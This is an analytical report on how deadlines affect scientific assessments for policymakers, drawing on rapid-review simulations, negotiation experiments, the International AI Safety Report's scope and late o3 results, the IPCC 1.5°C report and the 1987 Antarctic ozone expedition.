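In a systematic review, reviewers search several databases for all the studies on a question, judge the quality of each one and, where possible, combine the numbers into one result. This takes 67 weeks on average from registering the plan to publication. Rapid reviews skip some of the steps for officials who need an answer in weeks or months, which makes them the closest medical equivalent of an assessment written for a summit.

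For a long time, researchers knew little about how the shortcuts in rapid reviews affected the results. *A scoping review of rapid review methods* (Tricco, Antony and colleagues, 2015) identified 50 different approaches, only 16 of which appeared more than once. It found only four studies that compared rapid reviews with full ones. Three of them found that the results agreed, but none covered more than eight reviews.

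*Rapid reviews may produce different results to systematic reviews* (Marshall, Marshall and colleagues, 2019) tested the question on a much larger scale. The researchers took 2,512 reviews from the Cochrane Library, the main collection of systematic reviews in medicine, and recalculated each one's main pooled result without the studies that a given shortcut would have missed. The table shows some of their simulations. Each pooled result is an odds ratio comparing two treatments, and they considered a shift of less than 5 per cent unimportant.

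| Shortcut | Studies still included | Result moved by less than 5% | Moved by 5% to 30% | Moved by 30% or more | No usable data left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search only PubMed, the largest free medical database | 89% | 81% | 10% | 5% | 4% |
| Only studies from the last 20 years | 77% | 71% | 11% | 7% | 11% |
| Only studies from the last 10 years | 46% | 39% | 17% | 14% | 30% |
| Only studies from the last 5 years | 25% | 19% | 16% | 15% | 49% |
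| Leave out trials with fewer than 50 people | 77% | 68% | 15% | 7% | 10% |
| Leave out trials with fewer than 200 people | 30% | 28% | 16% | 10% | 45% |
| Use only the largest trial | 16% | 34% | 30% | 34% | 2% |

Searching one good database left four in five results practically unchanged, while a five-year limit changed or eliminated four in five. The median review had four studies, so losing two or three could easily change the answer or leave nothing to pool.

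How much this matters depends on what the reader needs. Marshall and colleagues use as a benchmark an earlier survey of 556 guideline developers and policymakers, whose median answer was that they would accept about a 10 per cent risk of a rapid review giving the wrong answer. Searching PubMed alone was the only shortcut that came close to that, and only if an odds ratio has to shift by 20 per cent or more to count as wrong. But a shifted odds ratio does not necessarily make a review's conclusion wrong, and a smaller comparison of 16 pairs of rapid and full reviews found important differences in only two.

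The shortcuts did not consistently favour one side. On average, they moved the pooled results by less than 5 per cent in either direction, and the excluded studies tended to be of lower quality. The most common change in significance was that an effect stopped being statistically significant, as one would expect with less data. A hurried review of this kind is therefore more likely to miss a real effect than to report one that does not exist. However, relying on the largest trial produced a significant result in 3 per cent of cases where the full review had found none.

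The PubMed figure is probably too optimistic, because it depends on a searcher finding every relevant study in the database, and in practice searches miss some. The same paper cites an analysis of 120 reviews in which MEDLINE, the main part of PubMed, contained 92 per cent of the relevant articles, but the reviewers' own searches retrieved only 73 per cent. How much time the shortcut saves is also unclear. Librarians in one survey needed five hours on average to adapt a search to another database, and reading the extra articles takes more time.

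### What the review shortcuts mean for AI

AI has no equivalent of PubMed. Much of the evidence is in preprints, company documents and the websites of testing organisations, so a search of one source would probably miss more than the 11 per cent of studies that such searches missed in medicine. Earlier work cited by Marshall and colleagues found that leaving out unpublished and non-English studies rarely affected the results of child health reviews. That is not a safe assumption for AI, where companies run some of the most important tests on their own models and may not publish them in full.

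The findings on age limits apply least to AI assessments. Few questions about current AI systems depend on studies from 15 years ago, so a panel could ignore most older work and lose little. An early evidence cut-off is a bigger problem because it removes the newest results. The Cochrane simulation did not test that, but it does suggest that excluding studies by date can do a lot of damage when the evidence on a question consists of a few studies, as it does for many questions about AI.

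Reports that rest a finding on one prominent benchmark or experiment take a shortcut similar to relying on the largest trial. A single large study often matches the full literature on whether there is an effect, but it is much less reliable on the size of the effect, which changed by at least 30 per cent in a third of the Cochrane reviews. A panel in a hurry could still use such a study to say that a risk exists, but it should be careful about repeating the study's estimate of the size.

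A rapid review that finds no evidence is less dangerous than one that gives a distorted result. Marshall and colleagues note that an empty review is unlikely to mislead and may prompt a fuller search. For AI, this holds only if the report explains how and where the panel searched. Otherwise, a minister may read "we found no evidence" as "there is no risk", when in fact the panel ran out of time.

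The simulation also did not cover having one person instead of two screen the studies or extract the data, which are among the shortcuts panels are most likely to take. This omission matters more now that AI tools can do part of this work. A panel that uses them could first test them on a sample that people have already checked, then decide how much of the second check to drop.

### Bargaining against the clock

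Agreements tend to come at the last moment. Alvin Roth, Keith Murnighan and Françoise Schoumaker demonstrated this in 1988 in experiments where people had a fixed time to divide a prize and got nothing if they failed to agree. Deals clustered near the end, and this timing varied much less with the details of the game than the terms of the deals did. Williams found a similar pattern in 1983 in a sample of lawsuits, where 70 per cent settled in the last 30 days before trial and 13 per cent on the day itself.

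If neither side loses anything by waiting, both want to hold out, because whoever makes the last possible offer can force the other to accept it or get nothing. An early concession may also suggest that a side needs the deal badly. In theoretical models where each side has its own private deadline, waiting can be the only rational strategy, and the side whose deadline comes first concedes everything.

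Shorter deadlines do not seem to make people more reasonable. In *Bargaining under time pressure from deadlines*, Karagözoğlu and Kocher (2019) compared pairs under different degrees of time pressure. Opening proposals, concessions and the average settlement were much the same, but pairs under more pressure were less likely to split equally and more likely to reach no agreement, especially if their opening proposals had been far apart. Last-minute deals made up a larger share of their agreements, but this effect disappeared once the authors also counted the pairs that reached no agreement.

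This evidence matters for texts that governments negotiate, such as a summit declaration or an IPCC summary, where delegates sometimes bargain through the last night. Each government can withhold its consent, which gives it the most leverage when time is short. A government that wants a finding softened therefore has a reason to keep objecting until the other delegates are tired and the interpreters are about to leave. Delegates' own departure times matter too. Those who had to leave the IPCC's Addis Ababa session early had no say in the final hours, when agreement was most likely.

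The experiments differ from such a meeting in other ways. Almost 200 governments can trade one paragraph for another or extend the session, which two students dividing a sum of money cannot do. The direction of the effects is more reliable than their size. The experiments give reason to expect late agreements, and more failures where positions start far apart, but no experiment can predict how many sentences a plenary will cut.

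Scientists who write a report among themselves have much less reason to hold out. Because Bengio has the final say over the International AI Safety Report, a contributor gains little by waiting until the last day to object. The UN Panel's members have to produce one report together, which leaves more room for brinkmanship, though only with each other. If a deadline harms such a report, the more likely causes are incomplete searches and rushed checking. An expert who objects late is more likely to have only just seen the paragraph than to have held the objection back.

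### What to cut when time runs short

In the Cochrane data, the most harmful shortcuts were blanket rules that excluded most of the literature, such as a five-year limit or a minimum of 200 participants, which left 45 to 49 per cent of the reviews with nothing to analyse. Searching one fewer database did far less harm, at least in a field where a single database holds nearly all the studies. Relying on one large study falls in between, because it usually shows correctly whether an effect exists but often gives the wrong size.

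The effect of cutting outside review is harder to measure. Carpenter's team argues that hurrying the last steps can multiply the odds of a serious correction later, while the FDA's economists argue that the effect is too small to detect. A secretariat cannot settle that disagreement, but wrongly cutting review could do more harm than wrongly keeping it. Two weeks of unnecessary review wastes two weeks, while an error in a headline finding can discredit the report with every government that commissioned it.

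In a negotiated text, deadlines cause trouble mainly in the passages where governments already disagree, so more time for the easy paragraphs would achieve little. Delegates could discuss the contested passages early, before anyone has to leave, though the experiments suggest that some will hold out anyway.

A panel can also answer fewer questions. Marshall and colleagues point out that rapid reviews are often narrower than full ones and tend to have experienced, well-funded teams, and that nobody knows how much of their speed comes from these differences and how much from the shortcuts. If it comes mostly from the narrower scope, a panel with six months would do better to cover fewer topics than to search badly for evidence on all of them.

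## Deciding what the report will cover

A panel may have to cover fewer topics to finish on time. Sometimes its authors decide late which ones to drop, when they see that a chapter will not be ready. Governments can also set the scope much earlier, by commissioning a report to answer one particular question for a meeting. Summit hosts have themes too, and authors who want ministers to read their work have reason to say more about those themes.

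In the IPCC, governments argue about scope early, when they approve the outline. Livingston (2018), in *Climate Science for Policy?*, a thesis based partly on interviews with IPCC authors, found that governments sometimes add topics at this stage, and that a report is more likely to get through final approval smoothly if it deals with their requests from the start. After the outline is approved, writing and review take three to four years. AI panels have had months, which leaves little time to discover that the outline was wrong.

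### What the second AI safety report left out

The *International AI Safety Report* became narrower between its first full edition and its second. The first (Bengio, 2025) gave thirteen risks a section each, while the 2026 edition has sections on eight. The table compares the two lists of contents.

| Part of the report | Only in 2025 | In both editions | Only in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious use | – | Fake content, manipulation, cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons | – |
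| Malfunctions | Bias | Reliability, loss of control | – |
| Systemic risks | Global divide in AI research, market concentration, environment, privacy, copyright | Labour market | Human autonomy |
| Risk management | Technical methods for privacy | General challenges, risk assessment, safeguards and monitoring | Societal resilience |

Both editions also discuss open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, but the 2026 edition moved the discussion from the chapter on risks to the chapter on managing risks.

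The six risks that lost their sections had filled about 38 of the 96 pages in the 2025 risk chapter. A subject can still appear in the text without its own section, but Bengio and colleagues confirm in a footnote that the new edition is narrower. They give bias, environmental impacts, privacy and copyright as examples of what the old edition also covered, but do not mention market concentration or the research divide there.

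The 2026 edition covers only "emerging risks", meaning those that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities. Bengio writes in his foreword that the team narrowed the scope after "extensive consultation". He argues that careful analysis is especially valuable where uncertainty is high, and that a narrower report complements other efforts such as the UN Panel. The team also cites the Bletchley declaration, which singled out misuse, loss of control and cybersecurity as frontier risks and recognised fairness, accountability and privacy as broader concerns.

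These are sensible reasons, but the handover left a gap. The team planned the second edition between February and July 2025, before the General Assembly had set up the Panel, and the Panel published nothing until July 2026. Delegates in New Delhi in February 2026 had only the 2025 edition to consult on bias, privacy or energy use.

It is not clear whether the deadline played any part. Dropping six existing sections saved the team the work of updating them, but it also added a section on human autonomy and more specific forecasts, so it was not simply cutting whatever it could. Bengio does not say whom the team consulted, what those people asked for, or whether anyone raised the delivery date. His account may be complete, but the published record does not rule out that time pressure or a government's wishes also mattered.

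### Did the summit hosts influence the scope?

The summits' titles changed while the report's stayed much the same. Governments met for an "AI Safety Summit" at Bletchley, an "AI Action Summit" in Paris and an "AI Impact Summit" in New Delhi. The report's contents suggest that its scope did not follow the hosts' interests.

India's main themes were access to AI and its economic benefits, but the writers dropped the section on the global divide in AI research. An edition written to suit the host would have kept that section and probably extended it. The change moved the report closer to the agenda of the Bletchley summit, two years and three summits earlier. The 2025 edition had more in common with its host's agenda, since its sections on the labour market and the environment matched two of the French hosts' themes for the Paris summit.

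The host's priorities do appear in the foreword by the Indian minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, who ties AI safety in India and the global South to inclusion and institutional readiness, and calls for fair access to computing power and data. He also lists "concentration of power" among the impacts the edition reviews, although no section has that title and the 2025 section on market concentration is no longer included. The minister's office may have worked from an earlier plan, or other sections may cover the subject. Either way, the foreword gives a rather different impression of what the report covers.

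### What the UN Panel may study

The UN Panel has a much wider mandate, which covers the opportunities of AI as well as its risks. UN General Assembly resolution 79/325 lists no topics for the Panel and lets its members set up working groups and consult outside experts informally. The members chose the topics of their first report under these terms.

The resolution does list topics for the Global Dialogue:

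- safe and trustworthy AI systems
- gaps in developing countries' capacity
- social, economic, ethical, cultural, linguistic and technical implications
- compatibility between different countries' approaches to governance
- human rights
- transparency, accountability and human oversight
- open-source software, open data and open models

The Panel does not have to follow this list. But each year the Dialogue's two co-chairs, whom the President of the General Assembly appoints, pick the main topics for discussion, and the Panel has an incentive to cover those topics if it wants governments to discuss its findings. The Assembly told the Secretary-General to find staff for the Panel "within existing resources", and otherwise relies on voluntary contributions. With a small staff and a yearly deadline, the members will also have to be selective.

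Governments ruled out only one subject, military AI, and they made the exclusion firmer as they negotiated. An early UN General Assembly draft only described the Global Digital Compact as dealing with the non-military domain. The next draft, from 24 June 2025, excluded the military development or use of AI from the scope of the resolution itself. The 17 July draft extended the exclusion to the activities of the Panel and the Dialogue, and the Assembly adopted that wording in August. The wording appears in the preamble, not in the numbered paragraphs that set out the Panel's tasks. An earlier General Assembly resolution, *Artificial intelligence in the military domain and its implications*, covers military AI and leaves out civilian uses.

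Civilian and military uses of AI are hard to separate, because a bank and an army can use the same model to look for software flaws. The resolution does not define military purposes, so the Panel's members have to decide, for instance, whether a cyberattack by a state-linked group falls within their remit. The calendar probably had nothing to do with the exclusion of military uses, because governments that do not want a UN panel examining their weapons would object under any timetable.

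### A question from a climate conference

A climate conference chose both the question and the date for the IPCC's special report on 1.5°C. In 2010, governments had formally agreed to limit global warming to 2°C above the pre-industrial level. In talks from 2013 to 2015, negotiators and scientists discussed whether that limit was strict enough. According to Carbon Brief's *In-depth Q&A* (2018), the report on these talks concluded that 2°C was not a safe limit, but that the science on 1.5°C was "less robust". Livingston went through 34 hours of recordings of the talks and found that when negotiators kept pressing IPCC authors to compare the two levels, the authors pointed to the lack of evidence.

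The Paris conference of December 2015 adopted the 1.5°C ambition and invited the IPCC to report in 2018 on the impacts of that much warming and the emission pathways that would lead to it. The geographer Mike Hulme found this order odd, writing in *1.5C and climate research after the Paris Agreement* (2016) that governments were in effect asking the IPCC to explain the implications of something they had already agreed.

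Scientists had published little about 1.5°C, largely because they assumed that 2°C was the lowest the world could achieve. Existing climate simulations were also poorly suited to studying it. Modellers usually start with an assumed path of emissions and calculate the temperatures that follow. Mitchell, James and colleagues (2016), in *Realizing the impacts of a 1.5 °C warmer world*, noted that for the lowest standard path, the models gave anything from 0.9°C to 2.3°C of warming. That range is nearly three times as wide as the half-degree difference between 1.5°C and 2°C that interested governments. Rainfall depends on what causes the warming as well as on the amount, so researchers could not simply take the rainfall at 1.5°C from a simulation that reaches that temperature and keeps warming.

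### Should the IPCC have refused?

Hulme argued that the IPCC could legitimately answer that it couldn't write such a report, or couldn't write it yet. He thought half a degree of global warming might matter, but that its effects on regional weather and local damage would likely be hard to distinguish from noise. The IPCC has no authority or money to commission research, and about 30 months was probably too short for others to do and publish new studies and for the IPCC to assess them. He also worried that governments would steer climate research towards short-term political questions at the expense of curiosity-driven work and research for other users, such as city planners.

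Mitchell and colleagues agreed that hasty studies might not be robust, and proposed experiments designed for the purpose. Modellers would simulate a ten-year period more than 50 times for each of three worlds (the recent climate, 1.5°C and 2°C), giving them enough data to compare the risks of rare events such as extreme heat. The team warned that without such work, the 2018 report would present all the economic constraints of meeting the 1.5°C target but could not show what damage meeting it would avoid. An assessment that goes ahead with too little research can therefore unintentionally favour one side, because more has been published on one half of the question.

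The IPCC accepted the invitation in April 2016, and governments approved an outline that October. Researchers who wanted their findings in the report had to submit papers by October 2017. *Scientists* (Pidcock 2016), a set of interviews for the website Carbon Brief, describes how they coped. Daniel Mitchell said that most of his colleagues were funded by grants for other projects and had to fit the work in. Myles Allen of Oxford convened a conference to get colleagues to publish quickly. He was certain that the report would not have a definitive answer. He also pointed out that the Paris text did not ask for a comparison with 2°C. Scientists had read that into the request because 2°C had been the target until then.

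The request did lead to a body of research. By the time the report came out, Carbon Brief had collected findings from about 70 peer-reviewed studies of how impacts differ at 1.5°C, 2°C and beyond. An article in The Conversation called the number of independent studies produced at such short notice unprecedented.

In *Taking science by surprise*, Livingston and Rummukainen (2020) studied this process through documents and interviews with the report's authors. They argue that politics framed the IPCC's work and that political negotiation gave 1.5°C its scientific meaning, turning it from an unrealistic target into a symbol of climate action. Livingston's thesis adds that well-established researchers can steer others towards work that coming assessments will need. The interviews are limited because many IPCC authors declined to talk to her and those who agreed were generally senior men. The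 study also concerns how the question arose and does not show that political pressure changed the answers.

### What the 1.5°C report found

The team of 91 authors and review editors worked through three drafts and 42,000 review comments. They concluded that human activity had already warmed the world by about 1°C, and that warming was likely to reach 1.5°C between 2030 and 2052 if it continued at the current rate. They found clear differences between 1°C and 1.5°C of warming.

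| | Warming of 1.5°C | Warming of 2°C |
|---|---|---|
| Tropical coral reefs | A further 90% of reef-building corals lost | Mostly disappear |
| Arctic summers without sea ice | One in 100 years | At least one in 10 years |
| Cut in net CO2 emissions by 2030, from 2010 | About 45% | About 20% |
| Net zero CO2 emissions | Around 2050 | Around 2075 |

At 1.5°C, about 420 million fewer people would frequently face extreme heatwaves than at 2°C, and seas would rise about 0.1 metres less by the end of the century. Limiting warming to 1.5°C would require "rapid and far-reaching" changes in energy, land use and industry. Only nine of the 90 scenarios for 1.5°C stayed below that level throughout the century, and the others exceeded it for a time. Nicholas Cradock-Henry, a social scientist at Earth Sciences New Zealand, has since told the Science Media Centre that the world is almost certain to pass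 1.5°C.

Hulme's scientific objection turned out to be partly wrong. The report identified differences in average temperature and hot extremes with high confidence, but did so for heavy rain and drought only in some regions. The imbalance that Mitchell and colleagues feared did not appear either, since the chapter on impacts was the longest, at 246 pages. This was possible because researchers had two and a half years of notice and were willing to drop other work.

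### How governments received it

Government delegates agreed on the IPCC report's summary line by line in South Korea in October 2018. Two months later, at the UN climate conference in Katowice, Poland, governments could not agree on whether to "welcome" the report or "note" it. According to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Daily report for 8 December 2018*, the draft text "noted" the report, and the small island states asked the conference's scientific advisory body to "welcome" it instead. The European Union, the least-developed countries and many others supported them. Saudi Arabia, Kuwait and Russia refused. The United States said that the IPCC's acceptance of the report did not mean that the US endorsed it. Someone suggested welcoming "the effort of the IPCC experts", but many countries rejected this as too weak, and the chair postponed the item to the next session.

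The objectors presented this as a procedural matter. Saudi Arabia's negotiator, Ayman Shasly, told Carbon Brief that everyone had already agreed on a "clean text" in the negotiating room. In Scientific American's *U.S. Stands with Russia and Saudi Arabia against Climate Science*, a State Department spokesman said the US would note the report and thank the scientists, but that welcoming it would "denote endorsement". According to the same article, both countries had dropped their objections to the summary in October.

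The conference eventually welcomed the "timely completion" of the report. The think-tank C2ES (2018) records that negotiators removed a passage summarising the main findings. Governments had asked for the report to be delivered in 2018, and the part they could all praise was its on-time delivery.

Giving the authors more time would probably not have changed this. All four objectors are large oil producers, and the report's pathways to 1.5°C include deep cuts in fossil fuel use. The conference that ordered the report had not committed to accepting its findings.

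### Choices for whoever commissions the report

A specific question like the one from Paris gives researchers a clear task and will probably get governments a usable answer, but it takes the conference's goal as given. An open mandate like the UN Panel's lets experts follow the evidence, but they may cover too many topics in too little depth or drift towards the agenda of the next meeting. A commissioner could combine the two by asking the panel a few questions and letting it choose what else to cover.

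Before a commissioner settles on a question, it helps to have a few specialists spend two or three weeks checking whether enough research exists to answer it. If it does not, the commissioner can fund new studies, ask a narrower question or accept that there is no answer yet. AI researchers can run many tests in weeks, whereas climate modellers need months or years, so a summit host could fund experiments when it commissions the report. But the researchers would need access to AI companies' models, which the host would have to negotiate early.

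Panels that narrow their scope should say which topics they have dropped, why, and who will cover them and by when. The 2026 edition did most of this, but it relied on a body that had not yet started work. A panel could instead include a short update on each dropped topic until the other body publishes, or cover some topics in alternate years. Short papers such as the Key Updates can cover topics left out of the main report. The panel should also publish its outline before drafting begins, so governments can object to it openly and readers can later compare it with the finished text.

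### Signs that the meeting set the scope

Readers can start by looking at whether the request for the report repeats a goal from a declaration, as the Paris request did. If it does, the question came from the meeting. The answer may still be reliable, but readers should check whether the authors were free to conclude that the goal was out of reach.

Readers can also compare successive editions with the themes of their summits. A topic that arrives with one host and disappears with the next probably came from the host. Publication dates are more useful in fields with an older literature, where a question studied mostly after governments asked for the report was probably studied because of the request. Most AI research is recent anyway, so readers would need better evidence, such as authors who say in their papers that they wrote them for the assessment.

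It is harder to tell whether a topic was dropped for lack of time. A chapter in the outline that shrinks to a paragraph in the final text is a strong hint, unless the authors explain that the evidence was thin. The length of a cut section is a weaker hint. The sections dropped from the 2026 edition of the International AI Safety Report had ranged from four pages on the global research divide to eleven on the environment, while a ten-page section on loss of control stayed in.

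## Closing the evidence and handling results that arrive late

Once a panel knows what its report will cover, the authors collect studies, and at some point they have to stop. Without an evidence cut-off, reviewers would comment on a text that had already changed, two chapters might describe different generations of AI systems, and a striking result from the final week could be included with almost no checking. Announcing the cut-off early also gives all researchers the same date to aim for, although, as Kenya argues at the IPCC, they do not all have the same chance of meeting it.

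The gap between the cut-off and the meeting depends on what has to happen in between. For its 2021 report on the physical science of climate change, the IPCC stopped considering new papers on 31 January and released the report on 9 August, 190 days later. In that time the authors finished the last draft, governments commented on it, and delegates agreed the summary line by line.

The first full edition of the International AI Safety Report needed no government approval, so the gap between the end of writing and publication was much shorter. Bengio gives 5 December 2024 as the end of the writing period. The report was published 55 days later, and the Paris summit opened 12 days after that. In those 55 days, which included Christmas and the new year, the team had to prepare a document with 229 pages before its references.

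The UK government added the executive summary in Arabic, Chinese, French, Russian and Spanish to its page for the report on 18 February 2025, a week after the Paris summit closed. During the summit, delegates apparently had no official summary in any official UN language except English.

### The o3 results

On 20 December 2024, fifteen days after the writing ended, OpenAI announced test results for o3, a model it had not yet released. Bengio responded with a two-page chair's note and placed it ahead of the report's key findings.

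In the note, Bengio wrote that o3 had done much better than any earlier model on some of the hardest tests of programming, abstract reasoning and scientific reasoning. On some tests it beat many, but not all, human experts. On one abstract reasoning test it reached a level that many experts, including Bengio, had until recently thought out of reach. A chart compared its scores with those of earlier models on five benchmarks.

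Bengio took the results as evidence that progress might stay fast or even speed up. The results suggested that developers could overcome earlier limits by giving a model more computing power while it works on a problem, a method called inference scaling. This makes models expensive to run, but he pointed to R1, a model the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025, as a sign that costs were falling. He also thought researchers needed to better understand how developers' own use of AI affects the speed of AI development.

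He was more careful about risk, writing that there was no public information about how o3 performed on open-ended, practical tasks, and nothing to confirm or rule out major new dangers. He noted that the same abilities could also help defenders. He advised readers to keep in mind that "AI has gained capabilities since the report was written".

Bengio did not list the passages this affected, but the subjects he mentioned match seven sections of the report.

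| Subject in the chair's note | Section of the January 2025 edition | Pages |
|---|---|---|
| Test scores in programming, science and reasoning | Current capabilities | 9 |
| Pace of progress, inference scaling, AI used to develop AI | Capabilities in coming years | 15 |
| Cyberattacks | Cyber offence | 7 |
| Biological attacks | Biological and chemical attacks | 9 |
| Loss of control | Loss of control | 10 |
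| Jobs | Labour market risks | 9 |
| Energy use | Risks to the environment | 11 |

A single announcement two weeks after the cut-off was relevant to these sections, which together fill about 70 of the 185 pages in the three main chapters.

Bengio does not explain why the team left those pages unchanged. One likely reason is that OpenAI had run the tests on its own model, which outsiders could not yet use. Another is that rewriting seven sections would have meant going back to the advisory panel and the outside reviewers a few weeks before the summit. Putting the new material in a separate note also made clear which text had been reviewed and which was Bengio's own reading. He wrote the note in the first person and was still working on it in the month of publication, since it mentions R1.

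The note was a reasonable way to handle the problem, but readers still had to work out a good deal for themselves. An official preparing a brief on cyberattacks would have learned that the risk assessment was out of date, but not whether Bengio now thought it too low, or by how much. Anyone who turned straight to the key findings would have missed the warning. The team could have added a line at the top of each affected section pointing back to the note, which would have taken an hour and needed no new review.

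### How far behind a report is when delegates read it

If the length of the tasks that AI systems can complete doubles every D days, it grows by a factor of 2^(d/D) over a gap of d days. The UN Panel's report of July 2026 gives a doubling time of four to seven months, or about 122 to 213 days. The second edition of the International AI Safety Report describes at least threefold growth in the length of coding tasks within a year, which implies a similar rate of one doubling every seven and a half months or faster.

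The Paris summit opened on 10 February 2025, 67 days after 5 December 2024. Over that gap, the factor is 2^(67/213), or 1.24, at the slower rate and 2^(67/122), or 1.46, at the faster rate. The table gives the same calculation for other gaps.

| Gap | Days | Growth if doubling takes 7 months | Growth if doubling takes 4 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| A cut-off one month before a summit (hypothetical) | 30 | 1.1 times | 1.2 times |
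| End of writing, first full edition, to the Paris summit | 67 | 1.2 times | 1.5 times |
| Cut-off to release, IPCC physical science report of 2021 | 190 | 1.9 times | 2.9 times |
| End of writing, first full edition, to the first Key Update | 314 | 2.8 times | 6.0 times |
| End of writing, first full edition, to the second full edition | 425 | 4.0 times | 11.2 times |

The IPCC row is only for comparison. Climate research moves much more slowly than AI research, and six months rarely changes the overall findings. But if an AI panel copied the IPCC's final stages at full length, the systems it described could have half or a third of the reach of those in use when the report came out.

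The calculation makes some generous assumptions. It treats progress as smooth, but progress comes in steps, so a two-month gap may contain several important releases or none. It also assumes that the text was up to date when the writing stopped. Studies take months to appear, and many of the systems they describe are already old by then, so the true lag is longer. Finally, task length measures what AI can do, mostly in software. Doubling it does not imply twice the danger, and evidence on subjects such as employment or energy use may age more slowly.

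The table is only a rough guide, but it suggests that a panel should put more effort into the period after the summit than into a later cut-off. Moving the cut-off from 67 days before the summit to 30 would reduce the growth that the report misses by the time of the summit from between 1.2 and 1.5 times to between 1.1 and 1.2, but would leave five fewer weeks for checking. Officials go on using a report long after the summit, and a later cut-off does almost nothing about the growth over the 14 months before the next full edition, which was between four and eleven times.

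### The Key Updates

Bengio's team responded to this problem with the Key Updates. When the first came out on 15 October 2025, Bengio, Clare and Prunkl argued in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* that the field was moving too quickly for a single yearly report. They wanted to give policymakers timely evidence while keeping the standards of the full report.

The full January 2025 edition covered what general-purpose AI can do, what risks it brings and how developers and governments can reduce them. The first Key Update covered capabilities and their implications for risk. According to PR Newswire's *Second Key Update of the International AI Safety Report released* (2025), the second, published on 25 November, dealt with risk management and technical safeguards. Splitting the subject this way let the team publish two papers in six weeks.

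Several people worked on each update, unlike the note on o3, which had one author. The first Key Update lists at least 20 authors, compared with the 96 experts who contributed to the January edition. The Australian government's *First key update* (2025) names the country's representative on the advisory panel and four Australian organisations that contributed. Three of them (the Gradient Institute, Old Ways New and Harmony Intelligence) had also reviewed the January edition, which suggests that the team kept much of its review network and asked it to read less.

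The updates came out faster than the full edition but covered less. In a statement, the International AI Safety Report described them as shorter, focused papers on critical developments, so someone has to decide which developments are critical, and subjects that change slowly are likely to be left out. Readers also have to combine the documents themselves, because the January text was not revised. An update is much easier to use if it lists the findings in the full edition that need revising.

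Timing was the weaker part of the remedy. Writing of the full edition ended 14 months before the next one was published. The first Key Update appeared more than ten months into that gap, and the second only 70 days before the next edition. Officials therefore had nothing newer from the team during the spring and summer of 2025, when the team was planning the second edition.

The Key Updates may since have stopped. The Australian government still counted only two when it revised its page on 1 June 2026, four months after the second edition came out. If no third has followed, anyone reading the second edition in December 2026 is relying on a text at least ten months old. At the doubling times above, the length of tasks that AI can complete would have grown by a factor of about 2.7 to 5.7 since that edition came out. The UN Panel's thematic briefs can fill part of this gap, but another body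 writes them, under a different mandate.

### The Antarctic expedition of 1987

Governments have also reached a major agreement while scientists were still collecting the evidence. In 1985, three researchers at the British Antarctic Survey reported that the ozone layer over Antarctica was thinning sharply each spring and linked the loss to chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), chemicals then common in spray cans and refrigerators. Other scientists blamed solar activity or changes in air circulation. An expedition in 1986 ruled out the solar explanation but could not determine whether CFCs or air circulation was responsible.

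The Airborne Antarctic Ozone Experiment was meant to do that. About 160 scientists, engineers and technicians went to Punta Arenas in southern Chile to measure the air in and below the hole with two NASA aircraft, an ER-2 (a civilian version of the U-2 spy plane) and a converted DC-8 airliner. They had to go when the hole formed, in the southern spring, which was also when governments were due to meet in Montreal. Zurer (1987), in *Complex Mission Set To Probe Origins of Antarctic Ozone Hole*, reported that atmospheric scientists felt under pressure to have an answer for the meeting. Robert Watson, NASA's programme scientist, hoped for a joint statement by the end of September.

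| Date | Expedition | Treaty |
|---|---|---|
| 9–10 April 1987 | | Scientists in Würzburg compare model results for the draft controls |
| 17 August | First ER-2 flight | |
| 23 August | Chlorine monoxide high inside the hole, ozone still level | |
| 16 September | Ozone low wherever chlorine monoxide is high | Governments sign the Montreal Protocol |
| 22 and 29 September | Last flights of the ER-2 and the DC-8 | |
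| 1 October | Preliminary findings presented in Christchurch | |
| May 1988 | Detailed findings presented in Colorado | |

Chlorine monoxide forms when chlorine destroys ozone, so finding high levels of it where ozone is low is strong evidence for the chemical explanation. The ER-2 collected measurements on 16 September, the day governments signed the treaty. The *Research Overview* by NOAA, the US agency that took part in the mission, counts them among the most compelling that the expedition made.

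The scientific advice negotiators had was five months old. According to a UNEP record of the talks, modellers at the Würzburg meeting ran identical emission scenarios based on the sixth draft of the protocol and compared the results. Benedick (2005), the chief US negotiator, reports that the models predicted no global ozone loss for at least twenty years at existing emissions. Most scientists regarded the ozone hole as an anomaly that might have natural causes.

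### Were the results held back?

Participants remember the link between the flights and the treaty differently. Murphy writes in *A look back at AAOE* that the results were not available for the protocol because governments signed it before the mission ended. Tuck (2017) writes in *The Airborne Antarctic Ozone Experiment 30 years on* that the results had an "immediate impact" on the Montreal meeting. Another participant, David Fahey, recalls in Sussman's *Closing the Ozone Hole* that Watson looked at raw data in Chile and then flew to Canada.

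These accounts are consistent if Watson brought an impression of the data but no finished results. As Murphy understands it, Watson and a colleague, Dan Albritton, could at least assure people that the mission would not undermine the protocol. None of the three describes anyone withholding findings from the negotiators. All three were writing or speaking long afterwards, so the details may be unreliable, but the dates alone explain why the strongest evidence was missing.

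However, the United States deliberately kept the ozone hole out of its case for the treaty. In a 1995 interview, which the climate blog Klimazwiebel (2015) published in full, Watson said he had advised officials to argue as if there were no hole. He believed the threat to the ozone layer worldwide was enough to justify controls. He feared that if governments gave the hole as their reason and it turned out to be natural, this "would backfire completely".

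The first reports from the expedition show how sensible this was, because a treaty that named CFCs as the cause of the hole would have been in difficulty after two weeks. On 2 October 1987, the Christchurch newspaper *The Press* reported the preliminary findings under the headline *Ozone layer loss worst on record*. NASA's Jim Margitan told reporters that the team was now sure both chemistry and weather patterns played a part. On 5 September, the aircraft had found a patch where ozone fell dramatically within 24 hours, and the team could think of no chemical process that would explain it.

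The hole still had influence even though it was left out of the argument. Watson said it was "irrelevant on paper" for the US government, but he thought it mattered a great deal to the Europeans, who had seen his satellite pictures of it. He told them that nobody had yet proved a human cause, but the pictures were probably more persuasive than that caveat.

### What happened to the late results

The expedition's scientists released their first conclusions much as Bengio later released his note on o3. The record of their end-of-mission statement, *Airborne antarctic ozone experiment (AAOE-87)* (1989), describes the findings as preliminary and as the scientists' own views, separate from their sponsors'. The scientists explained that they would normally have taken months or years to disclose anything, but that the public had good reason to be concerned. A fuller interpretation would follow after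 scientific meetings and peer review.

According to the Los Angeles Times' *The World* (1987), six US senators wrote to the UN Environment Programme in November 1987, asking it to call emergency meetings and have scientists consider the new data within six months. The detailed findings were first presented publicly at a conference in May 1988, which C&EN (1988) covered. Benedick dates the proof that CFCs were involved in the ozone hole to March 1988.

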